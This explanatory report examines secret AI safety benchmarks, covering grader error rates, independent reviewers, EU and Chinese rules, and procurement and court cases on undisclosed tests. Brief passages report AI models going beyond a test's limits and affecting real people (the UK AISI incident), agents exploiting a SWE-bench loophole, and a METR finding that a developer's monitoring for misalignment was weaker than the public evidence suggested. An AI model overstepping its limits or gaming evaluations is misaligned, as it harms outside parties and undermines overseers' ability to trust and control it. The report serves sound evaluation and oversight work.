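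For version 1.0, MLCommons used human reviewers only when it thought they were needed. Under its planned new system, qualified people will review cases on which the grader has low confidence, and MLCommons will track what share of its prompts human reviewers have validated. Reviewing low-confidence cases should help with borderline responses but will miss the grader's confident mistakes, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of all verdicts. That sample would have to be large. In the invented example, the grader passes 11,767 of the chatbot's responses, six of which are violations, so a reviewer would read almost 2,000 passed responses, on average, for each violation found.

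ARC Prize has gone further in inviting outsiders. It first announced an academic panel of four professors to audit its testing methods and oversee its use of hidden tasks. Its current policy lists three and describes their work as a high-level review that doesn't cover every result. The panel also advises on suspected cheating, but the board decides what to recommend.

ARC Prize takes money from AI companies, and five of them sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. Its policy says it names all its donors and gives them no access to hidden tasks and no say over results. It publishes results within 30 days of finishing a test or of the model's release, whichever is later. Board members and staff have to disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at any company whose models ARC Prize tests, and stay out of decisions about that company. The rule doesn't mention the panel, whose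 members could have similar ties.

These are good rules for a safety benchmark to copy, but grading is easier for ARC Prize. On its first two benchmarks, a program can check whether a grid of colours matches the answer. A panel that certified AILuminate's grader would have to read responses about fraud and suicide and compare its own verdicts with the grader's, not just review the policy.

A reviewer with access to confidential evidence can find weaknesses that the public evidence doesn't show. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used Anthropic's internal version of the report to assess the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was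 weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage.

A reviewer with access to AILuminate's grader might be similarly surprised, for example to find that it often missed violations in French. But the public might never hear about it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed any part of it, although it removed nothing.

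In November, METR had more access, but Anthropic redacted more of its evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It had the same right of disclosure for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer of a secret grader should insist on at least these terms, and on the right to publish without the maker's permission.

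When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and explained the differences. A grader's reviewer could do the same, so that buyers could see whether the maker had fixed a fault or persuaded the reviewer to overlook it.

Independence is harder to judge than access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A ban on owning shares doesn't cover friendships, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them.

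Secrets can also leak through a reviewer. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen in March a key for using public AI models, and had tried in May to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A maker could reduce the risk by letting reviewers use the grader on the maker's computers instead of sending them a copy.

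An accredited laboratory would have more formal oversight. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to be impartial, protect confidential information, validate their methods and estimate the uncertainty of their measurements. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory, approves it for particular tests and returns to check that it still meets the standard. Laboratories that test cryptographic products for NIST's validation programme need this accreditation.

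The standard also requires a laboratory that reports a pass or fail to have a rule for dealing with uncertainty. Such a rule would have helped in grading the chatbot that missed a "Very Good" with a ratio of 0.51. Sampling error alone gives that ratio a range of about 0.43 to 0.59, so the evidence isn't enough to tell which grade the chatbot should get. A laboratory might award the higher grade only if the whole range qualifies, or mark the result as borderline, and the buyer would know which rule it used.

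An accreditation body can't approve a laboratory to measure grader error until someone has written and validated a method for doing so. Accreditation also wouldn't show that the benchmark's rules are good. If the rules allow bad medical advice with a disclaimer, a grader that applies them without error will still pass it.

A government institute may be better placed to publish bad news, because it doesn't depend on the maker for money. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on this in August 2026, even though it had deliberately given the model internet access and the incident reflected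 badly on its methods. But the incident also shows that official testers make mistakes. Governments also have interests of their own, because they increasingly buy and promote AI.

An accredited laboratory looks like the best choice for measuring a grader's two error rates, because its method would be public and another laboratory could repeat the measurement. An academic panel would be better at judging whether the rules make sense.

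### What a maker could publish about a secret grader

A maker could publish some facts about its grader without giving developers a copy of it. A useful minimum would be:

- the grader's version, the date it last changed and a salted hash of its software, so that an auditor can later confirm which grader produced a result;
- its false-safe and false-unsafe rates, with margins of error, on chatbots that weren't in its training data;
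- how many responses people labelled to measure those rates, how the maker chose them and how often the raters disagreed;
- how much scores would change with a different grader or different instructions;
- whether the grader includes a model from any developer whose chatbots it grades.

The two error rates would be the most useful, because buyers could use them to correct a score. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

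*t* = (*m* − *u*) / (1 − *s* − *u*)

In the invented example, this correction turns the chatbot's measured 1.94% back into 1% and the reference system's 3.82% back into 3%. The grader's error rates needn't be known exactly. If people had labelled 2,000 acceptable responses, they would know the false-unsafe rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The corrected ratio would then lie between 0.21 and 0.42, and the chatbot would be rated "Very Good" anywhere in that range. Sampling error in the scores would widen the range somewhat.

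Some benchmarks already publish facts of this kind. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had its grader score 200 items per task ten times. The margins of error were about as large as the typical gaps between models next to each other in the rankings, so it advises readers to treat the rankings as broad tiers. *MÖVE* also names its grader, GPT-4o Mini, but a benchmark maker could publish the same measurements without naming the grader.

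One objection to publishing error rates is that they can show developers which hazards they can neglect. If the grader misses 2% of violations involving violent crime and 20% of those involving privacy, a developer in a hurry will work on violent crime first. The maker could avoid this by publishing only overall rates while the grader is in use and releasing the rates for each hazard when it retires the grader. Until then, buyers couldn't correct the grades for individual hazards to account for the grader's errors.

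Published rates also go out of date, because a new chatbot may phrase its refusals in ways that are new to the grader. The maker would have to remeasure the rates with fresh responses, at least for chatbots whose grades are close to a boundary. Having three raters label each of 2,000 responses takes 6,000 judgements, compared with 36,000 for the whole official test.

The rates also depend on who labels the responses. MLCommons commissioned psychiatric experts at Stanford to study responses about suicide and self-harm, because ordinary raters may miss some unacceptable ones. A grader could agree almost perfectly with ordinary raters and still pass advice that a psychiatrist would consider dangerous. For hazards like this, the maker should say what training its raters had.

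Finally, outsiders would have to trust the maker's figures. A maker that wanted a low error rate could measure it on easy cases. MLCommons could partly answer this objection by publishing a few hundred responses to its already public demo prompts, along with the grader's verdicts, and leaving out any responses that would help criminals. Anyone could then label the responses and compare their labels with the verdicts. A few hundred verdicts are probably too few to train a good copy of the grader, but they would show whether it flags one acceptable response in a hundred or one in ten.

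## What rules and standards ask of a test

Neither the EU's AI Act nor China's national safety standard for generative AI requires a company to pass a particular secret benchmark. The guidance that NIST and the international network of AI measurement bodies published in 2026 is voluntary, so it can't require one either. A company can still offer a score from a secret benchmark as evidence, and the rules affect how much that evidence is worth.

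### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on testing take effect on different dates for different companies. A July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI components that keep products such as medical devices safe.

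| Provision | Whom it concerns | What it requires or offers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with the accuracy declared in the instructions for use | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 55 and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluation under standardised protocols, and documents that describe it | August 2, 2025 |
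| Article 40 | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models | A legal advantage for following approved standards | August 2, 2026 |

Article 15 mentions benchmarks only once. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. The article doesn't require the Commission to produce a benchmark or companies to use one. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) offer their legal analysis in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* as a contribution to this future work.

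A provider may therefore measure accuracy on hidden items. Suppose a company declares that its hiring software is 94% accurate on 5,000 applications that an outside laboratory keeps secret. A buyer learns the metric and the figure but can't check the figure. Article 15 wouldn't obviously cover the invented fraud test, because that test measures refusals and a customer-service chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system.

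Recital 74, an explanatory passage in the Act, links these benchmarks to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments, which aims to make commercial transactions fair. An inspector can check a shop's scales by putting a known weight on them. To check a secret grader in the same way, an inspector would need responses whose correct verdicts are already known, and the maker's cooperation to run them through the grader.

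The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (those capable enough to cause very large-scale harm) to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A protocol can be public and standardised while the items stay secret, as in NIST's face-recognition tests. A test that only one organisation can run is harder to call standardised, but the article doesn't rule it out.

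Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail. They can base this description on "available public evaluation protocols and tools" or on other methods. The annex mentions public protocols first but leaves room for private ones.

A provider that relies on a hidden test has to document evidence that it can't fully inspect. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asked why a chatbot had failed 24 of the fraud prompts, the provider could only refer the Office to the test's maker. The maker could show the Office the prompts without publishing them, because Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain while applying the Act.

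### Tests by the AI Office

Certain high-risk systems need an outside assessment before their providers can sell them, and the Omnibus also makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment for the systems it supervises. The Commission has to delegate the work to approved testing bodies, and the provider pays for it. The Omnibus neither requires nor forbids these bodies to use undisclosed items.

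This role is narrow for now. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently need an outside assessment. The Office doesn't generally supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Office can also investigate the systems it supervises after they go on sale. It can order a company to provide access to a system and can appoint independent experts to help, so it could run hidden prompts. If the Office proposed a finding against the company, the company would have a right to see the Office's file, under negotiated terms. That right excludes confidential information and the Office's internal documents, but the Office may disclose anything it needs to prove an infringement. The Omnibus doesn't mention test items, so the Office might treat the prompts as confidential or release them as proof.

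### Codes and standards that companies may choose to follow

Providers of general-purpose models can rely on a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Commission publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, but following a code doesn't create a presumption that the provider has met its duties.

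An appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets rules for model evaluations. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the model's performance in the test rather than a fault in the method. It has external validity if the result also holds in real use.

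Hiding the test items helps internal validity by reducing contamination, which is a fault in the method. It does little for external validity, because it doesn't widen what the test covers. It also makes reproducibility harder to demonstrate, although a provider could argue that a result is reproducible if the AI Office or an independent expert can rerun the test confidentially. A fully private test whose maker allows no reruns would fit the reproducibility requirement poorly.

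Harmonised standards are voluntary but have more legal weight than codes. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, authorities must presume that a system or model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers those requirements. The company doesn't have to prove compliance another way, and anyone who disputes it has to rebut the presumption.

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that the Commission requests a standard, and European standards organisations led by CEN and CENELEC draft it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the published standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies. As a fallback, *Article 41* of the Act allows the Commission to set common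 specifications itself.

A secret benchmark would carry the most weight in the EU if a listed standard named it and set a pass mark. Companies that passed could then claim the presumption of conformity with the requirements it covered. But Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards that are clear and consistent. Hidden items may be compatible with that, while a hidden pass mark would be hard to reconcile with it because companies wouldn't know what the standard required.

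### China's question banks

China has a more specific rule, which relies on tests that companies write for themselves. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) sets safety requirements for generative AI services. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English in May 2026.

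The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory. It probably has more force in practice, because it supports the filing and registration of services that could shape public opinion. In its introduction, CSET doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release models. Several of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

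The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from subverting state power to promoting violence, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company writes three banks of questions and tests its service on random samples from them.

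| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated ones | At least 90% of responses free of the listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 political, social and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | Topics such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

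The 90% pass mark is in the main text. The sizes of the banks, the samples and the two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, so a company may have some freedom to test differently.

The Chinese method's bank of questions that a chatbot should answer is a good idea, and other safety tests could copy it. A chatbot that refuses everything would get full marks on the fraud test but fail the Chinese one for refusing ordinary questions about history or health.

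Because the rules are public, outsiders can also find their weaknesses. The content-safety bank needs only 20 questions on each of the seven risks to other people's rights, which include harm to their health, reputation and privacy. If a company writes only the minimum, its service could respond unsafely to all 140 of these questions and still pass with 93% by answering the other 1,860 safely. The refusal test might not catch this, because its question bank doesn't have to cover those seven risks. Fraud has no category of its own, so a service might pass without answering any questions about scams.

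A bigger weakness is that the company holds the questions. It has to update each bank at least once a month, but the method sets no minimum number of new questions, so replacing one might be enough. A service that is safe on 80% of new questions would score 90% on the bank if it had memorised safe responses to half of it.

The standard even suggests something close to this. One of its examples of safety measures during training is a bank of questions that make the model produce risky outputs, which the company uses to improve the model before testing it again. This is a sensible way to repair a chatbot, but the standard doesn't clearly separate the training bank from the banks for the final assessment. A company that uses the same questions for both will learn little about how its service responds to new ones.

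Scores from different companies also aren't comparable, because each company writes its own test prompts and its own procedures for deciding whether a response is unsafe. One company might ask directly for a forged medical certificate, while another might hide the same request in a story. The same chatbot could score 98% on the first company's prompts and 85% on the second's.

### A regulator's own questions

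GB/T 45654-2025 is meant for regulators and outside evaluators as well as companies, but it doesn't specify whether officials reviewing a service should use the company's question bank or their own questions. Part of the method seems to allow their own. To check how a service handles copyright, for example, an assessor enters test questions through the service's ordinary interface, and the standard doesn't require those questions to come from the company.

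A regulator's undisclosed questions would make up for some of the weaknesses of a company's own question bank. The company couldn't train on them in advance, and every company could face questions of similar difficulty. But a company that failed might not know why, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the regulator had been stricter with one company than with another. This would be a serious problem in a test of political content, where reasonable graders may disagree about what harms the "national image".

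A regulator can use secret questions to check the results a company reports under the public rules. Suppose a company reports that 97% of its responses are safe, and the regulator tests the same service on 300 undisclosed questions covering the same 31 risks. If only 88% of those responses are safe, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The regulator would have good reason to ask whether the company had trained on its own test questions or written easy ones.

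The regulator still couldn't be sure that the service deserved to fail. With 300 questions, a score of 88% is consistent with a true rate of about 84% to 92%, which includes the 90% pass mark. The regulator would need well over 1,000 questions to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below 90%. It would also have to show that its own questions weren't unusually hard, for instance by testing other companies' services on them.

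This combination resembles the compromise that Truong and colleagues propose. The categories, the pass mark and the sampling method are public, and only the regulator's questions are secret. A company could prepare for all 31 risks but would gain little from memorising its own question bank.

### Guidance on hidden items

The international network's July 2026 document addresses secrecy more directly. It notes that keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private can reduce the risk of contamination, and it advises evaluators to inspect a benchmark's items by hand, where possible, before choosing it. Evaluators can't inspect the items in someone else's secret test, although a public sample such as AILuminate's 1,200 demo prompts would help.

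The network also recommends holding items back from the evaluators. Evaluators often adjust their instructions and settings to get the best performance from a model, and by doing so they can overfit to a benchmark even if the model's developer has never seen it. The network suggests using two to five items for initial exploration, 70–80% for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score, with no item in more than one group. Evaluators can split a fully public benchmark this way, but the split doesn't protect against a developer that has trained on the items.

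On the fraud test, this split would leave 200 to 300 of the 1,000 prompts for the final score. That is too few for a safety grade, because a chatbot with a true violation rate of 2% would usually score between 0.4% and 4% on 250 prompts. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for adjustments.

A more basic limitation for safety tests is that the document mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes refusal tests and measurements of how models tend to behave. Its advice on contamination is still sensible for AILuminate or the fraud test, but a company couldn't claim that either test followed guidance written for that kind of benchmark.

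The network built on AI 800-2, the draft on automated benchmarks that NIST published in January 2026. NIST's aims for the draft include valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations, and secret items can make those aims conflict. NIST took comments until March 31 and asked which practices were established and which were still emerging. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contributed findings on the reliability of AI agents, which bear on reproducibility because agents' scores can vary from run to run.

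In separate advice about cheating in evaluations, NIST recommends that evaluators share transcripts, or at least information about how they set up and reviewed the test. It suggests they can release data on a representative subset of tasks and still preserve a held-out set. For example, after people discovered that the version history of the projects in SWE-bench gave AI agents a loophole, outsiders could check the published records to see how much it had affected the scores.

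NIST also runs secret tests, but it doesn't offer them as proof of compliance. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme began with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to its announcement. Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST then tests leading models on them. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results may not carry over to new data or tasks, and says that nobody should present its report as an endorsement of a product. A supplier could still quote its AITE score to a buyer, but the score wouldn't show that NIST considered the product safe.

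ISO/IEC 42119-8 is part of the international series on AI testing that MLCommons is helping to develop. It is still a draft, so companies can't yet use it to show compliance with a finished standard. Its treatment of held-out items, contamination and reproducibility could change before publication. ISO sells most of its standards, so even a published method may not be free to read. European courts have already ruled on public access to standards that have legal effects.

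### Specifying a method or naming a test

A future standard could deal with hidden items by specifying a test method. It might require at least 1,000 unpublished prompts on fraud, a violation rate of no more than 3%, a check of the grader against human verdicts, and a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. Any qualified laboratory could then write its own prompts, so a leak at one wouldn't spoil the others' tests, and companies wouldn't depend on a single organisation.

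However, laboratories would sometimes reach different verdicts on the same chatbot. If its true violation rate was 2.5%, about one laboratory in eight would fail it by chance, even if all their prompts were equally hard and their graders made no mistakes. A chatbot with a true rate of 3.5% should fail, but each laboratory would have about a 22% chance of passing it. A company that paid five laboratories to test it would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one pass. The standard would therefore need to require larger tests and the disclosure of every result. With 12,000 prompts per test, chance alone would rarely change either verdict.

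A standard could instead name one private test, such as AILuminate. Every company would face the same prompts and the same grader, so buyers could compare grades more easily. But this would give the test's maker power over who could use the standard. MLCommons, which makes AILuminate, can permanently ban a developer that breaks its rules. The grade is optional at present, but if a harmonised standard required it, a banned developer would lose its easiest way to show that it complied with the law.

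It would also be unclear which version of the test the standard meant. Under the usual convention, which GB/T 45654-2025 follows, a dated reference means that only that edition applies, and an undated one means that the latest edition applies. Both options work badly for a secret benchmark. A dated reference to AILuminate 1.0 would oblige companies to keep using its original prompts and grader, even after prompts had leaked. With an undated reference, MLCommons could change what companies had to achieve without approval from any public authority. It has already replaced its group of graders with a single one, according to Messing, and it plans to retire and add prompts continually.

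A standard could avoid much of this by specifying the method and letting a public authority approve particular tests that follow it. The authority would examine the prompts and the grader in confidence, approve each version for perhaps a year, and try to approve tests from more than one maker. During that year, a maker could replace leaked prompts as long as the reference system's violation rate stayed within, say, half a percentage point of its earlier value. The maker would need new approval to change the grader or the pass mark.

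## Can a secret test decide a purchase or survive a challenge?

A company can lose a sale because of its grade on a secret test, even if no law or standard mentions the test. Suppose a national pensions agency wants a chatbot to answer questions from retired people, and will accept only chatbots with at least a "Good" on the invented fraud test. A "Good" requires a violation rate less than 1.5 times the reference system's. The grader flags 31 of one supplier's 1,000 responses and 20 of the reference system's. The ratio is 1.55, so the chatbot gets a "Fair" and the supplier loses the contract.

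With two fewer flags, the grade would have been "Good", so the supplier asks to see the 31 prompts and the responses that failed. The test's makers refuse. The prompts passed through the supplier's servers, but the supplier had promised to delete them.

### Private buyers and MLCommons' planned label

If the buyer were a private bank, the supplier would probably have no right to see anything. Private companies can agree to use almost any test, and a bank can usually turn down a supplier without giving a reason. A supplier in a strong position could negotiate a contract that fixes the version of the test, allows a retest and stops the bank from cancelling over a borderline grade.

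MLCommons invites organisations to start referring to its benchmarks and planned risk labels when they assess vendors. In February 2026, it announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by a coalition that includes KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program is meant to let developers run private benchmarks before they release a model, for practice or for an official result. It also includes a framework for adapting the benchmarks to other languages, regions and industries. The risk labels would summarise the results for non-specialists, including those who make procurement decisions.

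Its legal terms are much more cautious. MLCommons provides its benchmarks "as is" and states that no result creates a warranty or guarantee. It accepts no responsibility for any service that people use or reject because of its results. The disclaimer covers gross negligence, though some courts won't enforce one that broad. Under terms like these, a bank whose "Good" chatbot helped a fraudster couldn't expect compensation from the test's makers, and neither could a supplier that lost a sale because of a wrong grade.

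A non-profit could hardly insure every purchase that relies on its grades, so some disclaimer is reasonable. But then nobody guarantees the grade the buyer relies on. The bank can instead make the supplier guarantee the chatbot's safety in the contract. The supplier then bears the loss if the grade is wrong, which gives it even more reason to want to see the test.

Two other terms would affect a dispute. Buyers may compare AILuminate grades only if they come from the same benchmark, version and language, so a bank shouldn't rank a supplier tested in English against one tested in French. Owners may discuss practice results only internally, so a supplier with a poor official grade might break the rules by showing the buyer a better practice score.

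MLCommons doesn't appear to have launched the risk label yet. In September 2026, the list of benchmarks on its website included AILuminate but no label. Buyers who accept the invitation can use only the existing grades.

### What a public buyer must disclose

A public agency has less freedom than a bank because it must treat bidders equally. The European Court of Justice's *TNS Dimarso NV v Vlaams Gewest* (2016) sets out how much an agency in the EU must tell bidders in advance.

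In 2012, Belgium's Flemish Region invited bids for a housing survey worth about €1.4 million. It announced that quality and price would each count for 50 points out of 100. The evaluation committee rated the quality of each bid as high, satisfactory or low, a scale the region hadn't published. Three of the four bids were rated high, and the cheapest of those three won. Dimarso, whose bid was the most expensive of the three, sued.

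The Court held that an agency doesn't have to tell bidders what method it will use to evaluate and rank their bids, but the method must not change the published criteria or their relative weights. It also repeated that an agency can't apply sub-criteria it hasn't announced. To prevent favouritism, the agency normally has to settle its method before it opens the bids.

The ruling interpreted a 2004 directive that the EU has since replaced. *Is a contracting authority obliged to disclose its evaluation methodology?* (2019), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, finds little change in this area and considers the principles still relevant. *Disclosure of evaluation methodology in public procurements*, by another law firm, Bevan Brittan, criticises the judgment for leaving important questions unresolved.

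If the tender documents name the test and its published rules, the hidden prompts are part of the method for measuring resistance to fraud, much as the three-level scale was part of the method for measuring quality. The pensions supplier could still argue that each prompt is an unannounced sub-criterion, but that is probably too broad.

The argument is much stronger if the prompts don't match the published design. If the design covers fraud against customers but 300 of the 1,000 prompts are about tax evasion, the agency has applied a criterion it never announced. If the design lists ten scams without weights and 600 prompts concern one of them, the agency may have applied a hidden weighting. The makers could let bidders check for both faults by publishing the number of prompts on each topic, which would reveal very little about any single prompt.

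Under the ruling, an agency may set the weights of sub-criteria after the deadline for bids only if, among other conditions, knowing them earlier couldn't have affected how bidders prepared. This condition applies to weights, not to methods of evaluation. If courts extended it to test questions, the fraud prompts would fail it, because the supplier could have trained on them had it known them earlier. The same reasoning would prevent any public buyer from using an unseen test.

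Letter grades may be a bigger legal problem than hidden prompts. The Court doubted that the Flemish scale respected the promised weights, because the three bids that tied on quality were ranked by price alone, but it left the decision to the Belgian court. The same problem could arise if the pensions agency promised 50 points for safety and awarded them by grade. Chatbots with ratios of 0.6 and 1.4 would both get a "Good" and the same points, although one broke the rules more than twice as often. The agency could avoid this by scoring the ratio itself.

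A fixed test also fits the rule about settling the method early better than one whose prompts keep changing. The agency should name the test version in the tender documents, and its makers could publish a salted hash of that version's prompts and grader before the deadline.

If MLCommons launches its label, public buyers in the EU will also have to follow Article 43 of the current procurement directive. It allows an agency to require a particular label only if, among other conditions, the label's requirements rest on objectively verifiable criteria and the agency accepts equivalent labels. A losing bidder could reasonably ask how anyone can verify a verdict from a secret grader.

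US federal disclosure rules are similar. For competitive negotiated purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* requires an agency to state every factor and significant subfactor that will affect the award, and their relative importance. The agency must evaluate proposals only on those factors, but it doesn't have to disclose its rating method. A hidden prompt that fits a stated factor would therefore probably be acceptable.

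The official who chooses the winner may use other people's reports but must exercise independent judgement. That would be hard to show if the official rejected a chatbot solely because of a grade that nobody at the agency could check.

American bidders also have some right to an explanation. If an agency negotiates with the bidders still in contention, it has to tell each one about significant weaknesses in that bidder's proposal. An eliminated bidder can request a debriefing. The pensions supplier might learn which kinds of prompt its chatbot failed, without seeing the prompts. But if the test's makers gave the agency only a grade, the agency could pass on only that grade.

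These rules are changing. The council in charge issued replacement text for this part of the regulation in September 2025, according to a notice from the US health department, HHS. Agencies have adopted such text individually, and the National Law Review reports that formal proposals to amend the regulation followed on June 23, 2026. A supplier would have to check which version governed its bid.

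### Whether a law can depend on a secret test

The supplier would have a stronger case for disclosure if a law required the grade, because people should be able to read the rules that bind them. The European Court of Justice gave this argument some support in case C-588/21 P in March 2024. An Irish transparency group and Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes laws and standards online, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, and the Commission had refused.

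The Court annulled the refusal because there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. CEN and CENELEC, which publish the standards, emphasise in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the judgment doesn't question their copyright.

If a harmonised standard required a "Good" on the fraud test, the supplier would therefore have a strong claim to read the standard for free. The ruling doesn't extend to the test's prompts, though the supplier could argue that they should be public too because they help decide who passes. The case was about public access to documents that the Commission held, and the regulation at issue wouldn't cover a private organisation's prompts unless an EU institution had a copy. Even then, the institution could argue that releasing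 them would ruin the test.

A rule is also different from a question that checks whether someone follows it. A learner driver can read every traffic law without knowing which route the examiner will choose.

The distinction no longer holds when the published rules don't settle the answer. AILuminate's rules, for example, don't settle whether a story that contains a usable scam message should pass. If a secret grader always fails such stories, suppliers have to follow a rule that none of them can read. The argument for accessible law is therefore a stronger objection to secret grading rules than to secret prompts.

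### Secret tests of people

American courts and lawmakers have dealt with similar disputes over tests of people. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a power company's aptitude tests. Ten employees had applied for six jobs maintaining plant instruments, and none had passed. Their union asked for the questions, the answer sheets and the scores with names attached.

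The company had already given the union studies comparing test scores with job performance. Its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the union had also received about 146 sample questions. The company offered to show the tests and answer sheets to a psychologist chosen by the union, but the union declined. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, then ordered the company to give everything directly to the union.

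The Court voted five to four to reject the order to hand over the tests and answer sheets, because the order didn't adequately protect their secrecy. The Court doubted that a judge could punish the union for breaking the order's restrictions. It also held that the company could refuse to release employees' named scores without their consent. It didn't decide whether the union needed the tests for its complaint, because the company hadn't raised that issue in time.

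The fraud test's makers could cite this case to keep the prompts from the supplier, and the supplier could ask for an independent expert, citing the company's offer. The company's psychologists would also go through the questions and answers with any applicant who asked, an option the supplier lacks.

The comparison is imperfect because American labour law requires employers to give unions relevant information, while a benchmark's makers have no such duty to a supplier. The power company also had better evidence that its test worked than the fraud test's makers did, because it had compared employees' scores with their supervisors' ratings.

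New York Education Law's *Disclosure of test contents*, passed in 1979, requires organisations that run admissions tests to file the scored questions, the answers and the scoring rules with the state within 30 days of releasing results. The filings are public records. Test-takers can later obtain the questions, their own answers and the correct ones, for no more than the cost of providing them.

The current law has large exceptions. In a year with seven or more regular test dates, the SAT's makers can comply by releasing four versions. The makers of the MCAT, the medical school admissions test, need to file only one version every four years. The law also covers only tests that people pay for themselves. New York Education Law's *Definitions* excludes civil service tests, which are used to fill government jobs and are the closest parallel to a test for a government contract, so the law offers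 the pensions supplier little direct support.

The medical colleges' association, which runs the MCAT, had challenged the law. It argued that disclosure would force it to write an expensive new test each time and would use up a finite supply of good questions (Education Week, 1990). A federal judge ruled in 1990 that the law conflicted with the association's copyright.

In *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that ruling but didn't hold that disclosure was lawful. It sent the case back because the two sides disagreed about whether the association could reuse disclosed questions, and a judge shouldn't have settled that without a trial. The court also barred the state from enforcing the law against the association in the meantime, according to *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Cuomo*.

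The state's expert had cited a study of TOEFL, a test of English. The study suggested that once enough old questions were public, seeing them would give candidates a negligible advantage, so the test's makers could eventually reuse some. This doesn't apply to AI, because a developer can easily train a model on 10,000 questions, while few students could memorise that many.

Disclosure proved practical for some large tests. Education Week (1991) reports that other organisations, including the College Board, adopted disclosure policies nationwide. FairTest, which campaigned for disclosure, claims in *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing* that released exams helped students and experts challenge tests for bias and inaccuracy, and that test makers earned millions by selling collections of them. A safety benchmark, however, has far fewer customers to pay for new questions.

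New York's law requires a test's makers to keep any challenge to a question's wording or scoring, along with any written reply, in a file that anyone can request. This rule would suit a secret benchmark well. The fraud test's makers could publish similar exchanges and remove the text of any prompt still in use.

A lawsuit by Houston teachers is closer to the problem of a secret grader. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated teachers partly by scores that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The district conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores, and the teachers' expert couldn't either, even with much more access. If someone found a mistake, the district wouldn't promptly correct it, because a new calculation would cost money and might change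 every other teacher's score.

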